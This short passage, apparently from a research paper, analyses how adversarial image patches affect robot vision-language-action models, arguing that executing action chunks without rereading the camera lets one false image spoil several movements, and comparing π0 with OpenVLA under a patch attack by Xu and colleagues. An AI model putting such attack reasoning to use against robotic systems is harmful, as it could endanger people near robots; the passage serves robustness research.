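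A robot that carries out a chunk of actions without reading its camera cannot correct a mistake until the chunk ends, so one false image can spoil several movements. But an attack that starts and ends between two camera readings has no effect. π0 outputs chunks and failed less often than OpenVLA under Xu and colleagues' patch, but it also has a second camera and different training. Separating these effects would require attacking one model while varying only the number of movements it makes between camera readings.
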